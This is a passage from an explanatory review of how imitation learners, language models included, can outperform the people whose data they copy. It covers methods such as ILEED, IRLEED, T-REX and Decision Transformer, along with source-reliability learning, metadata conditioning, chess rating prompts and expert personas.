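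Beliaev and colleagues give a small example with three situations, three actions and two demonstrators. The first situation needs only skill 1, the third needs only skill 2, and the second needs both.

| Situation | Ideal probability of the best action | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 | Ordinary imitation | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs skill 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Needs both | 0.5 (two tied) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
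| Needs skill 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Ordinary imitation averages the two people's behavior, while ILEED recovers the ideal policy in all three situations. ILEED doesn't need labels showing who is skilled, because assuming that the two people have different skills fits their recorded behavior better than assuming that they are identical.

### When the estimate finds the ideal policy

Different combinations of skill and policy can explain the same record. If two demonstrators have skills of 0.8 and 0.4, we would see the same actions as if their skills were 1.0 and 0.5 and the ideal player acted randomly 20% of the time. Even with more data, we can't tell these explanations apart if the skills in each situation can vary freely.

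Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED recovers the ideal policy under several conditions. Demonstrators must make errors of the assumed kind, every demonstrator must have some chance of reaching every situation, and the imitator must be able to represent the ideal policy. The network describes the skills each situation needs as a list of numbers, and these lists must be correct. Finally, situations must overlap in the skills they need, so that raising everyone's estimated skill in one situation would imply the wrong skills in others. Formally, each situation's list must be a weighted sum of other situations' lists, and no consistent rescaling of everyone's skills may fit all of them. Adding demonstrators makes such a rescaling less likely to exist.

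This ambiguity doesn't matter if the imitator always picks its most likely action. Mixing a policy with random actions brings its probabilities closer together but doesn't change their order, so both explanations above lead to the same choice. For the same reason, ordinary imitation at temperature zero would also choose the ideal player's most likely action with enough data. Under ILEED's own assumptions, then, it helps mainly when data are scarce or the imitator samples its actions.

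### What ILEED gained in tests

The first tests used small grid worlds in which a computer-controlled character has to reach a goal. The demonstrators were copies of one trained program, each with a different amount of random behavior. In one experiment, Beliaev and colleagues drew ten demonstrators that acted randomly up to half the time, trained ILEED on only 1,000 recorded actions, and repeated this 100 times. ILEED beat the best demonstrator in every trial when the grid was empty and in 95% of trials when the character had to pass through a gap in a strip of lava. It did so in 29% of trials with moving obstacles and in none when the character had to fetch a key and unlock a door.

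These figures come from running the fit 20 times from different starting points and keeping the model that made the recorded actions most probable. With a single run, ILEED beat the best demonstrator in 63% of the lava trials instead of 95%. Choosing among the runs required no scores, so how well a model fit the recorded actions was a useful guide to how well it played.

ILEED can outperform ordinary imitation even when all the demonstrators are equally skilled. In the obstacle task, when all ten demonstrators followed the trained program 99% of the time, ILEED scored 0.94 and ordinary imitation scored 0.63. Since there were no differences in skill to detect, the gain must have come from allowing for random errors or from another difference in training.

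One test used demonstrations from six people who had remotely controlled a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Two of them were good at it, two were average, and two were worse. The table compares ILEED with BC-RNN, the strongest ordinary imitation method tested.

| Operators in the training data | BC-RNN success rate | ILEED success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Average | 45.3% | 53.3% |
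| Better | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and average | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Average and better | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED's gain over other algorithms was about seven points with operators of similar skill, under four points on average with two groups combined, and zero with all six operators. If the gain came mainly from recognizing skilled operators, it should have been largest when the data mixed good and bad ones. However, the results average only three runs, so the pattern may partly be chance, and the data sets also grew as the groups were combined. The test also doesn't show whether ILEED beat the best operator.

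Chess provides better evidence on whether ILEED can recognize skill. ILEED trained on endgames with only kings and pawns, played by people rated between 1000 and 2000 and grouped into five rating bands. From the moves alone, it estimated the bands' skills as 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.9328 and 0.9329, in the same order as their ratings, though the top two were almost tied. Each demonstrator was also a whole band of players, which is much easier to rate than an individual with a few games. ILEED ranked the bands correctly but still played badly. Its average move lost the equivalent of 3.3 pawns, compared with 4.0 for ordinary imitation and 12.3 for random moves.

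All these tests used one skill level per demonstrator, because letting skill vary by situation hadn't improved the results. To test specialists, Beliaev and colleagues combined the lock, lava and empty-grid tasks and simulated one expert in each. Outside their specialty, the experts followed the trained program with a fixed probability and otherwise acted at random. The scores are averages over the three tasks.

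| Skill outside the specialty | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

ILEED easily beat the best specialist when all three had almost no skill outside their own tasks, but did worse than the best specialist when they were fairly good at everything. Imperfect copying helps explain the difference. ILEED lost five points even with perfect demonstrations (last row), so combining specialists had to gain more than that to beat the best one. When skill outside the specialty was 0.5, the best demonstrator was already within four points of a perfect one.

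With the weakest specialists, ILEED needed information about both who was acting and the situation. It scored only 0.19 with one skill level per demonstrator, and 0.10, the same as ordinary imitation, when the researchers hid the demonstrators' identities. Even with both kinds of information, it mostly failed to unlock the door, so it didn't fully combine the three specialists' skills.

### Demonstrators who are consistently wrong

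ILEED represents mistakes as random actions, so it cannot describe someone who confidently does the wrong thing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) introduced a successor, IRLEED, that can. IRLEED uses inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the goal behind people's behavior and then looks for the actions that best achieve it.

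In IRLEED, all demonstrators share a true goal, but each has a bias $\epsilon_i$ about how valuable things are and a precision $\beta_i$ that measures how consistently they choose what seems best to them. Demonstrator $i$ takes an action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta_i Q_i(s,a))$, where $Q_i$ is how good the action and its later consequences seem under that demonstrator's bias.

Suppose two actions are truly worth 1 and 0. An unbiased person with a precision of 2 chooses the better one 88% of the time. Someone with the same precision who overvalues the worse action by 1.5 sees values of 1 and 1.5, and chooses the better one only 27% of the time. Raising this person's precision to 10 makes their choices more consistent but worse, with the better action chosen less than 1% of the time. Taking this person's most common action would always select the worse action.

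Beliaev and Pedarsani also prove a limit similar to the ceiling on plain sampling. When standard inverse reinforcement learning treats all demonstrators as one expert and each contributes equally, the resulting policy's score equals the demonstrators' average. IRLEED can exceed this limit by separating each demonstrator's biases from their common goal.

However, the method isn't guaranteed to find the true goal, because adding something to the common goal and subtracting it from everyone's bias fits the data equally well. To discourage such solutions, the method penalizes large personal biases, which amounts to assuming that whatever people have in common is correct. If everyone overvalues the same thing, the method will tend to treat that as part of the goal.

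IRLEED was tested on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft, with three simulated demonstrators each time. The table shows results for the landing task when the learner had no practice in the simulator. A score of 1 equals the best demonstrator's score.

| Demonstrators | Average demonstrator | ILEED | Standard method | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
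| Imprecise and biased | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Precise but biased | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |

These are clear gains over the best demonstrator, but that demonstrator was not very good. In the first row, the best demonstrator scored 171 points, which puts IRLEED at about 229, while an unbiased and precise demonstrator scored 277. When all the demonstrators were that good, IRLEED scored 0.98 and had no room to improve.

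Weak demonstrations can still make the learner worse. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined records from a skilled, a mediocre and a very poor program controlling a simulated hopping robot. IRLEED learned more from the mixture than the standard method did, but it would have done better with the skilled program's record alone.

In *Imitating the Imperfect* (November 2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues use a different clue, that good actions come more often from better demonstrators. They assume that each person's record mixes actions from one good policy and one poor policy, in unknown proportions. Their method, LEOS-IL, trains a network to guess who took each action. Suppose two people supply equal amounts of data, and the good policy accounts for 90% of one person's actions and 10% of the other's. Then 90% of good actions come from the first person, and 90% of poor actions come from the second. Guessing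 who acted therefore separates good actions from poor ones. LEOS-IL alternates between sorting the actions this way and estimating each person's proportion of good actions.

Sorting alone doesn't show which group of actions is the good one. Estimating reliability through agreement has the same mirror problem, but there one could assume that people are usually right. Pan and colleagues wanted a method that works even if most actions are poor, so they ask an expert to check a few actions. They used five checks in their main tests, and one worked about as well. LEOS-IL then trains in the simulator, using its own estimate of how good each action is as the reward.

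They tested it on simulated robots with six demonstrators, whose shares of good actions ranged either from 10% to 90% or from 5% to 15%. It beat ILEED and the other methods that learned from the same mixed data by wide margins. They didn't compare it with the individual demonstrators, but we can estimate the best demonstrator's score by averaging the scores of the good and poor policies, weighted by that demonstrator's shares of good and poor actions.

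| Simulated robot | Best demonstrator (90% good) | LEOS-IL | Best demonstrator (15% good) | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,216 | 6,085 | 2,091 | 5,932 |
| Cheetah | 14,756 | 8,751 | 5,818 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 310 | 305 | 86 | 195 |
| Walker | 5,130 | 3,959 | 1,317 | 2,962 |

LEOS-IL beat the best demonstrator on all four robots when every demonstrator performed poorly. When one demonstrator was good, it roughly matched that demonstrator on two robots and fell well short on the other two. ILEED's results with specialists showed the same pattern.

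The results with poor demonstrators are still impressive, because about 90% of the recorded actions came from the same poor policy, so an imitator that copied the most common behavior would have failed. But besides the expert, the researchers also gave LEOS-IL the rough fraction of the data that was good. When they set this fraction to 20% instead of the true 10%, its score with the ant fell from 5,932 to 1,757. The demonstrators were also artificial mixtures of exactly two policies, whereas real people do a task badly in many different ways.

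### Adding rankings or practice

A learner can also use someone's judgment of which demonstrations are better, instead of estimating skill from behavior. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to assign a reward to each moment so that higher-ranked demonstrations receive more total reward. A second program then practices in the environment to earn as much of this reward as possible.

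This can let the learner perform far better than any recorded demonstration, which voting could never do. Suppose three simulated robots run at one, two and three meters per second, and someone ranks the faster ones higher. A network that learns "faster is better" will also give a high reward for running at six meters per second, and the robot may learn to do so through practice. T-REX often scored more than twice as well as the best demonstration in tests on simulated robots and Atari games.

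But a ranking gives the learner information that an ordinary imitator doesn't have, namely which demonstrations did well. In the robot tests, the researchers ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. T-REX also worked when the rankings contained many errors, and when the researchers simply assumed that a demonstrator still learning the task did better in later attempts than in earlier ones.

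D-REX, the successor to T-REX, makes its own rankings, so it needs none from humans. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) first train an ordinary imitator and then make it act randomly more and more often. They assume that more randomness makes it worse, so they rank its behavior from least to most random and apply T-REX to the rankings. The method beat the demonstrator on simulated robots and Atari games.

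The researchers also prove a condition under which this kind of learner is certain to beat the average demonstration:

$$J^*-J_D>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J^*$ is the best possible total score and $J_D$ is the demonstrations' average. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the learner's behavior differs from ideal behavior, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any moment. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 adds 2 points to the right side, so the demonstrations must average more than 2 points below the best possible score. Poor demonstrations meet the condition more easily because they leave more room for improvement. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for beating the demonstrations' average, and it doesn't guarantee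 beating the best demonstration.

D-REX relies on the assumption that the demonstrator is better than chance, so it treats anything that becomes rarer as the imitator acts more randomly as valuable. This works for staying upright or moving forward, but it would also make a demonstrator's bad habits look valuable, since random behavior would disrupt those too. Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, developed a related method that treats poor demonstrations as the result of inaccurate estimates of reward. They prove a condition for surpassing the demonstrations that, unlike D-REX's theorem, does not assume the reward is a weighted sum of features.

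A few rankings can also help an imitator decide which demonstrations to copy. In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues give every recorded action a weight. Their method trains on the weighted actions and checks whether the learned reward ranks a small set of demonstrations correctly. If not, it changes the weights to improve the ranking and trains again. The weights don't depend on who acted, so the method can use the good parts of an otherwise poor demonstration. The researchers prove that the weights converge under certain conditions, including that better imitation of the weighted data also improves the ranking.

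| Method | Information besides the recorded behavior | Practices in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| ILEED | Who took each action | No |
| IRLEED | Who took each action | Optional |
| LEOS-IL | Who took each action, a few expert checks, the share of good data | Yes |
| T-REX | A ranking of the demonstrations | Yes |
| D-REX | None, but it assumes that randomness makes behavior worse | Yes |
| Confidence-aware imitation | A ranking of a few demonstrations | Yes |

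A learner can practice in a video game or simulator, where it sees the results of its actions. Practice is much harder to arrange for questions about history or medicine, where writing another answer doesn't reveal whether that answer is true.

### Combining facts that no one person knows

All these methods look for the best available demonstrator or action. An imitator can also beat every demonstrator by combining facts that different people know, as in Cunningham's example of the missing sum. Suppose one person knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer won. Neither can say which award the film's writer won, but someone who had read both could.

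Abreu and colleagues tested this with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. Each simulated expert knew a single cluster of facts. The training data contained the individual facts and 80,000 two-hop sentences, each combining two facts known to the same expert. Each test question combined facts from two different experts, so no single expert could answer it.

A language model with one billion parameters learned almost all the individual facts but answered only 34% of the test questions correctly. That figure overstates how often it combined facts, because always guessing the most common award, regardless of the film, scored 20%. Stating the individual facts in more varied language raised the model's accuracy to 37%.

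The researchers' explanation of why a model might combine facts at all is that doing so can be simpler than memorizing. To memorize every two-hop sentence, the model needs one entry for each. To work out the answers, it needs one entry for each individual fact, plus some fixed cost for learning to look up one fact and then another. A learner that prefers the simplest explanation of its data should therefore start combining facts once

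$$\text{two-hop sentences in training}\;\ge\;\text{individual facts}+\text{fixed cost}$$

The artificial world had about 54,500 facts, so 80,000 sentences should have been enough unless the fixed overhead was above 25,500 entries. The model's low score suggests that this kind of lookup has a larger overhead in real networks than the simple theory allows, or that real networks don't reliably learn the simplest explanation.

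Accuracy rose above 60% when the model first wrote down the intermediate answer, such as the writer's name. This turns one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could answer, so the model only has to retrieve the right fact at each step.

Newer work helps explain why combining facts silently is so difficult. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that a model often retrieves the correct intermediate answer but then fails to use it in its later layers. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) made the test stricter by using intermediate answers that never appeared in any two-hop training example. A standard network answered almost none of these questions. They then designed three networks that explicitly pass the intermediate answer to a second round of processing. Two of them answered almost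 perfectly when trained only on the final answers. But when these two were trained to predict every word, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined, even though they could still recall both facts.

As with the missing sum, this way of beating every demonstrator doesn't involve judging reliability. In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, the model couldn't have answered the test questions by giving any expert more weight, because no one's writing contained the answers.

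Reliability matters again once the experts make mistakes, because a combined answer usually depends on every fact being right. If an imitator picks the correct version of each fact 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both facts right in a two-fact answer only 81% of the time, and all five right in a five-fact answer only 59% of the time.

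## Asking a language model to answer as an expert or from consensus

An imitator can pick the correct version of a fact more often if it can tell which writers know the subject. Text often contains signs of the author's skill, called markers of expertise, such as the players' ratings in a chess record, the address of a web page, or the words "I'm a cardiologist" at the start of an answer. A user can add a marker to the input to request the answers that skilled writers would give.

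For question $x$ and marker $m$, a perfect imitator gives answer $y$ with probability

$$p(y\mid x,m)=\sum_i p(i\mid x,m)\,f_i(y\mid x)$$

As before, $f_i(y\mid x)$ is how often demonstrator $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. The weight $p(i\mid x,m)$ is the probability that demonstrator $i$ wrote the text, given the question and the marker $m$. The marker changes only these weights, which assumes that it reveals nothing about the answer except through its author. That is reasonable for a rating or a job title, but wrong for a grade that somebody gave to one particular answer, which needs a different formula.

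If the marker names one person, the imitator gives that person all the weight and, under plain sampling, scores exactly what that person scores. With three people who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, naming the best one raises the imitator's score from 70% to 90%, the highest score it can reach by naming one person.

An imitator can outperform its best demonstrator if the marker selects a group whose errors cancel when the imitator samples at a low temperature. It can also do so if a general marker such as "expert" selects lawyers for legal questions and doctors for medical ones, which has much the same effect as specialists writing most of the text in their fields. A user could also request more skill than anyone in the data has, such as a chess rating of 3500, but this relies on the imitator extrapolating correctly.

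A marker can also correct a vote that would otherwise pick the wrong answer. In the chess position where 40% of players find the right move and 45% make the same tempting mistake, suppose strong players supply a fifth of the moves, and that 70% of them find the right move and 20% make the mistake. An imitator at temperature zero always makes the mistake without a marker, but always finds the right move with a marker that selects the strong players, so it does better than they do.

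The marker doesn't have to be precise. In this example, the right move becomes the most likely once the strong players' weight rises from 20% to just over 27%. That happens if strong players are more than 1.5 times as likely as other players to carry the marker.

### Learning which sources to believe

When a marker and the answers appear in the same document, ordinary training is enough to connect them. Games with a rating of 2000 in the header contain different moves from games with a rating of 1000, so an imitator that uses the rating predicts the moves better. It doesn't need to learn that a higher rating is better, because the user who requests a high rating already knows that.

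Learning that a source is reliable is harder, because the evidence of its reliability is usually in other documents. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy in language models, points out that models often don't see several documents at once during training, let alone several on the same subject. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn a source's reliability anyway.

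They used Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a collection of facts about famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random string. One document might state that "xyz" means Cleopatra, while another asks what xyz did and gives the answer "queen". Every statement about what a string meant began with one of two tags, each a random string of six characters.

In the first stage of training, statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and statements with the other tag never did. In the second stage, the model was trained on statements about new people, some with each tag, but no questions. The researchers then asked it about the new people. Its answers fit the statements better when the statements had the tag that was reliable in the first stage. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. Since the tags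 had no meaning of their own, the difference must have come from the first stage.

The tag made no difference when statements with either tag were right half the time. But when statements with the reliable tag were right 95% of the time and those with the unreliable tag 5% of the time, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. Within the Pythia family, this effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

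However, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly which person a string stood for, the model discounted the unreliable source but did better on statements with a completely new tag than on statements with the reliable one. They couldn't explain the new tag's advantage, which didn't appear when they combined the two stages into one.

The cause of the main effect is also uncertain. The researchers found some evidence that the first stage changes the network so that learning a statement with the reliable tag also improves its answers to related questions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect as inferring a source's reliability from facts elsewhere in the training data. That would resemble Dawid and Skene's method, which also scores a source by its agreement with the rest of the data, and could go wrong in the same way if a misconception is common enough.

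This is the most direct evidence that a model trained only to predict text can learn which sources are reliable. But the data were artificial, and the reliable source in the main experiment was always right, so the model could not be more accurate than that source.

### Source names in ordinary text

Web addresses are a natural marker because developers usually have them and discard them before training. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's site name in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on ten standard tests as a model trained normally on 50% more text.

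A user can also put a site name in front of a question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three question sets when the input contains no worked examples.

| Site name before the question | Common sense | Basic science | Harder school science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 43.2 |
| Fact Monster, a trivia and reference site | 60.9 | 52.4 | 45.7 |
| 4chan, an anonymous message board | 53.6 | 47.8 | 41.1 |

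The names don't have to be real. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable one for each of the ten tests, such as "factquizmaster.com", and these raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2%. The same names raised a normally trained model's score only from 55.7% to 55.8%, because that model hadn't learned to connect such names with different kinds of text.

It is hard to say whether the model outperformed the people who wrote the web pages it learned from, because nobody tested those writers. Most adults would probably do well on common-sense questions, so the improvement from 55% to 61% more likely reflects the model recovering part of what the writers knew than exceeding it.

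Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) got weaker results in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models of about the same size with web addresses, topics or quality scores in front of the text. Addresses helped when the test input included five worked examples, but not when it included none. The researchers couldn't reproduce the benefits that Gao and colleagues had reported, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

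Quality scores had almost no effect. A program had scored each page from 0 to 5 for educational value. The model trained with these scores averaged 46.6% on nine tests, or 47.0% with "Quality Score: 5" in front of the questions. A normally trained model scored 46.7% without any marker. The creators of the text collection had already selected it for quality, so the scores may have varied too little to be useful. A page can also be more educational than others without being more accurate.

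Markers in training can even do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with them were worse at inferring the type of source from a short input. When a model always receives the source's name, learning to recognize the source from the text improves its predictions less.

### Requesting a chess rating

Chess players have ratings that measure their skill, so researchers can use chess to test whether asking a model to play like an expert produces expert play. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million online games, with both players' ratings at the start of each record. Allie then played thousands of games against people on Lichess. When it was given a rating equal to its opponent's and chose moves by plain sampling, it was roughly even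 with players rated below 2100 but did worse against stronger ones.

| How Allie chose its moves | Performance against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling, with its opponent's rating in the header | 2136 |
| Always the most likely move, with 2500 in the header | 2260 |
| Plain sampling plus a fixed amount of search | 2318 |
| Plain sampling plus more search in difficult positions | 2528 |

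According to the formula, a perfect imitator with 2500 in its header would play at 2500. Allie fell more than 350 points short, so putting a rating in the header didn't even produce play at that rating. Always choosing the most likely move added 124 points, much less than the 450 that the weakest ChessFormer model gained over its rating cap. Strong players work out several moves ahead before choosing, and a network that predicts their moves in one pass may not be able to play as well.

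Search supplied some of that missing calculation. Allie explored possible continuations and estimated who would win from each, which it had learned to do from the results of human games. An imitator trained only on moves wouldn't have those results. Even with search, Allie didn't beat its best demonstrators, since about one Lichess player in 250 is rated above 2500.

A model can also infer skill without being given a rating. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network on 16 million games with no ratings in the text. From the network's internal activity, a simple classifier could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when the network was untrained.

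He then changed the estimate directly. He averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the network's activity while it played. This raised the network's score against the weakest setting of Stockfish from 69.6% to 72.3%, and from 16.7% to 43.2% when each game began with 20 random moves.

The classifier labeled 99.4% of games that began with random moves as played by weak players, so the model was probably predicting how weak players would continue. Raising the model's skill estimate restored much of its normal strength but didn't make it stronger than its demonstrators. The average rating in the training games was 1690, which Karvonen says was above the model's level.

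An imitator trained on text might similarly answer a badly spelled question the way people who usually reply to such questions would, even though it could predict a better answer for a different audience.

*ChessGPT* (2023) reports that the quality of its model's chess moves barely changed with the rating in the input, and suggests that the model may have learned an average way of playing for all ratings. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) instead connected a text model to a specialized chess network, and the network's play varied smoothly with the rating in a written request.

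### Requesting a successful answer

Labeling individual answers can achieve more than marking their authors' skill. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes a simple version that sorts recorded replies into bins by score, labels each bin, and trains a model to predict replies from the labels. A user then requests a reply with the top bin's label.

To see how much this can help, let $r(x,y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ succeeds, and let $\bar r(x)$ be the demonstrators' average success rate on question $x$. Among successful answers, $y$ appears with probability

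$$p(y\mid x,\text{success})=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{\bar r(x)}$$

An imitator that samples from these probabilities succeeds at the rate

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x,\text{success})\,r(x,y)=\bar r(x)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\bar r(x)}$$

where the variance is over the answers that demonstrators give. If 40% of the answers to a factual question are right and the labels are accurate, the variance is 0.24 and the success rate rises from 40% to 100%. The imitator can then beat every demonstrator even under plain sampling, but only because somebody has already checked the answers.

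*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a version of this result for sequences of actions. Perfectly imitating the successful attempts never lowers the success rate, but it helps very little if the recorded actions were about equally likely to succeed. In the paper's example, people choose equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, while always choosing the better option would give 50.5%.

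If chess players choose equally often between a move that wins 48% of the time and one that wins 52%, imitating only the winners raises the win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Many choices in chess resemble this example. Winners also make many poor moves that their opponents fail to punish.

The gain is much larger when one action decides the outcome. *Decision Transformer* (2021) trained a network to act using records labeled with the score still to come. In one test, a character had to pick up a key in one room, walk through another, and open a door in a third. The records came from 10,000 random walks, about 3% of which succeeded. When asked for success, the network succeeded 94.6% of the time, while an ordinary imitator succeeded 1.6% of the time. The network far outperformed its demonstrator's average, but about 300 of the recorded walks had already reached the door.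 Imitating only the successful walks worked just as well.

Asking for a higher score than any in the record is less dependable. *Decision Transformer* reports that its network could sometimes extrapolate beyond the recorded scores, for example in the Atari game Seaquest. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) found that, with simulated robots, a simple network's score rose with the requested score until the request neared the best recorded score, and could then fall sharply.

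The Decision Transformer's score stayed level instead. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it was ignoring requests outside the range it was trained on, so they changed the network to combine each request with the description of the robot's situation. Its score then fell too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that training does not constrain what a network does with a request far above anything in the data.

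*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) describes a more basic limit. When requests stay within the range of recorded scores, the standard method can't beat the best recorded attempt, even if combining parts of different attempts would. Suppose one player scores 50 points in the first half of a game and 10 in the second, and another does the reverse. Combining the two good halves would give 100, but an imitator asked for 60, the total each player scored, follows one player or the other. If it scores 50 in the first half, it has only 10 points left to request, so it copies the weaker second half.

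Requesting a high score can also select for luck. Suppose one action always earns 10 points, and another earns 20 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. A request for 20 points always leads to the second action, which earns only two points on average. This is consistent with Russo's theorem because the imitator does become more likely to reach 20 points, even though it earns fewer on average than it would by choosing the first action.

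### Expert personas

People often begin a request to a chatbot with a role, such as "You are an expert in law". Such a role indicates skill less precisely than a chess rating does, and chatbot models have usually had further training after imitation. The formula therefore describes these models only approximately.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested expert roles on nine open models and 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model and the kind of role, accuracy improved or showed no significant change on 78% to 100% of the tasks. One large Llama model improved on 37% of tasks when its role named a fairly specific field. A Gemma model with very narrow roles did worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%. Details irrelevant to the task, such as a name or a favorite color, lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points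 in the worst case.

Giving a model a role seems to change the character of its answers more than their accuracy. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which had used a role. The table compares answers without a role to answers from the best-performing method of choosing a role.

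| Quality | No role | Selected expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six qualities | 4.39 | 4.38 |

Roles slightly improved answers to requests for advice and worsened answers to requests for an explanation. An expert's caution may help someone with chest pain, but it mostly hinders someone who wants to know how interest rates affect inflation.

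*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on requests in which real users had assigned a role, and on the same requests with the role removed. Including the role changed scores for expert depth by −0.2 to +19.8 points and scores for correctness by −4.6 to +9.1. Correctness scores rose for seven of the eight models, but a language model did the scoring and may have given higher scores to answers because they sounded expert. With the role included, all eight models scored 17 to 30 points lower on following explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas.

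The small effect on accuracy makes sense if the model already answers as well as it can. Suppose experts are right 90% of the time and other people 60%. In a model that purely imitates web text, an expert role might increase the weight given to experts from 20% to 80%, raising accuracy from 66% to 84%. If later training has already increased that weight to 95%, a role that increases it to 99% raises accuracy only from 88.5% to 89.7%. Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that a model should ideally be competent without being told to act as an expert, in which case the role would not improve its accuracy.

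Giving the model an expert role may also lead it to imitate the wrong people. In ordinary text, people who say they are experts don't always know the most, and real experts often just answer the question. Even without a role, a technical question indicates that its readers are probably specialists. At temperature zero, which Luz de Araujo and colleagues used, a role can change the result only if it changes which output is most likely.

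Naming a real expert seems to retrieve opinions more readily than skill. In *MIMEO*, Kassis (2026) built a tool that collects a person's public writing and talks into a file for a language model. With these files, the model answered all 20 of a set of obscure questions about four people's documented views. It answered at most 10 without the source material, and 15 to 17 with a keyword search of that material. But the model found 94% to 97% of the flaws planted in engineering tasks with or without a file, so the tasks were too easy to show whether the files conveyed a person's judgment as well as their opinions.

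### Consensus documents

Encyclopedias, review articles and medical guidelines usually combine several people's judgments before publication. An imitator that reproduces their content benefits from that work without having to determine who is reliable.

Suppose nine doctors are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, and a guideline states whatever most of them believe. The guideline is then right 98% of the time. If each doctor and the guideline supply equal amounts of text, an imitator is right about 82% of the time under plain sampling. Adding a marker that selects the guideline raises its accuracy to 98%, well above any doctor's 80%. The gain would be smaller in practice because doctors often make the same mistakes, as the radiologists did.

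The imitator has then beaten every individual doctor, but if the guideline committee also counts as a demonstrator, the imitator has only matched the committee. Either way, the committee did the pooling, and the model only had to learn what the word "guideline" indicates.

The marker is especially useful when reference works correct a popular mistake. If most people who mention Australia's capital in passing think it is Sydney, lowering the temperature makes the imitator more likely to repeat the error. Encyclopedia articles that list Canberra as the capital may be a small part of the record, but with an encyclopedia marker the imitator gives them most of the weight. It does the same when the encyclopedia is wrong, which makes it more likely to repeat the encyclopedia's errors.

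The trivia site in the experiment by Gao and colleagues is a marker of roughly this kind, and it improved accuracy on every question set they tried. Putting Wikipedia's web address first also made a model's writing much less offensive. This shows the model had learned Wikipedia's tone, which is easier to learn than which facts Wikipedia gets right.

The difference matters for questions that no reference work covers. A guideline might discuss two diseases separately but not a patient who has both. To predict well what a committee would have concluded about that patient, the imitator has to weigh the evidence much as the committee would. It might instead produce an ordinary doctor's guess in the confident style of a guideline. The persona studies suggest that this is a real risk, since assigning a role made answers sound more expert without reliably making them more accurate.

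## How shared errors cap the gain and mislead reliability estimates

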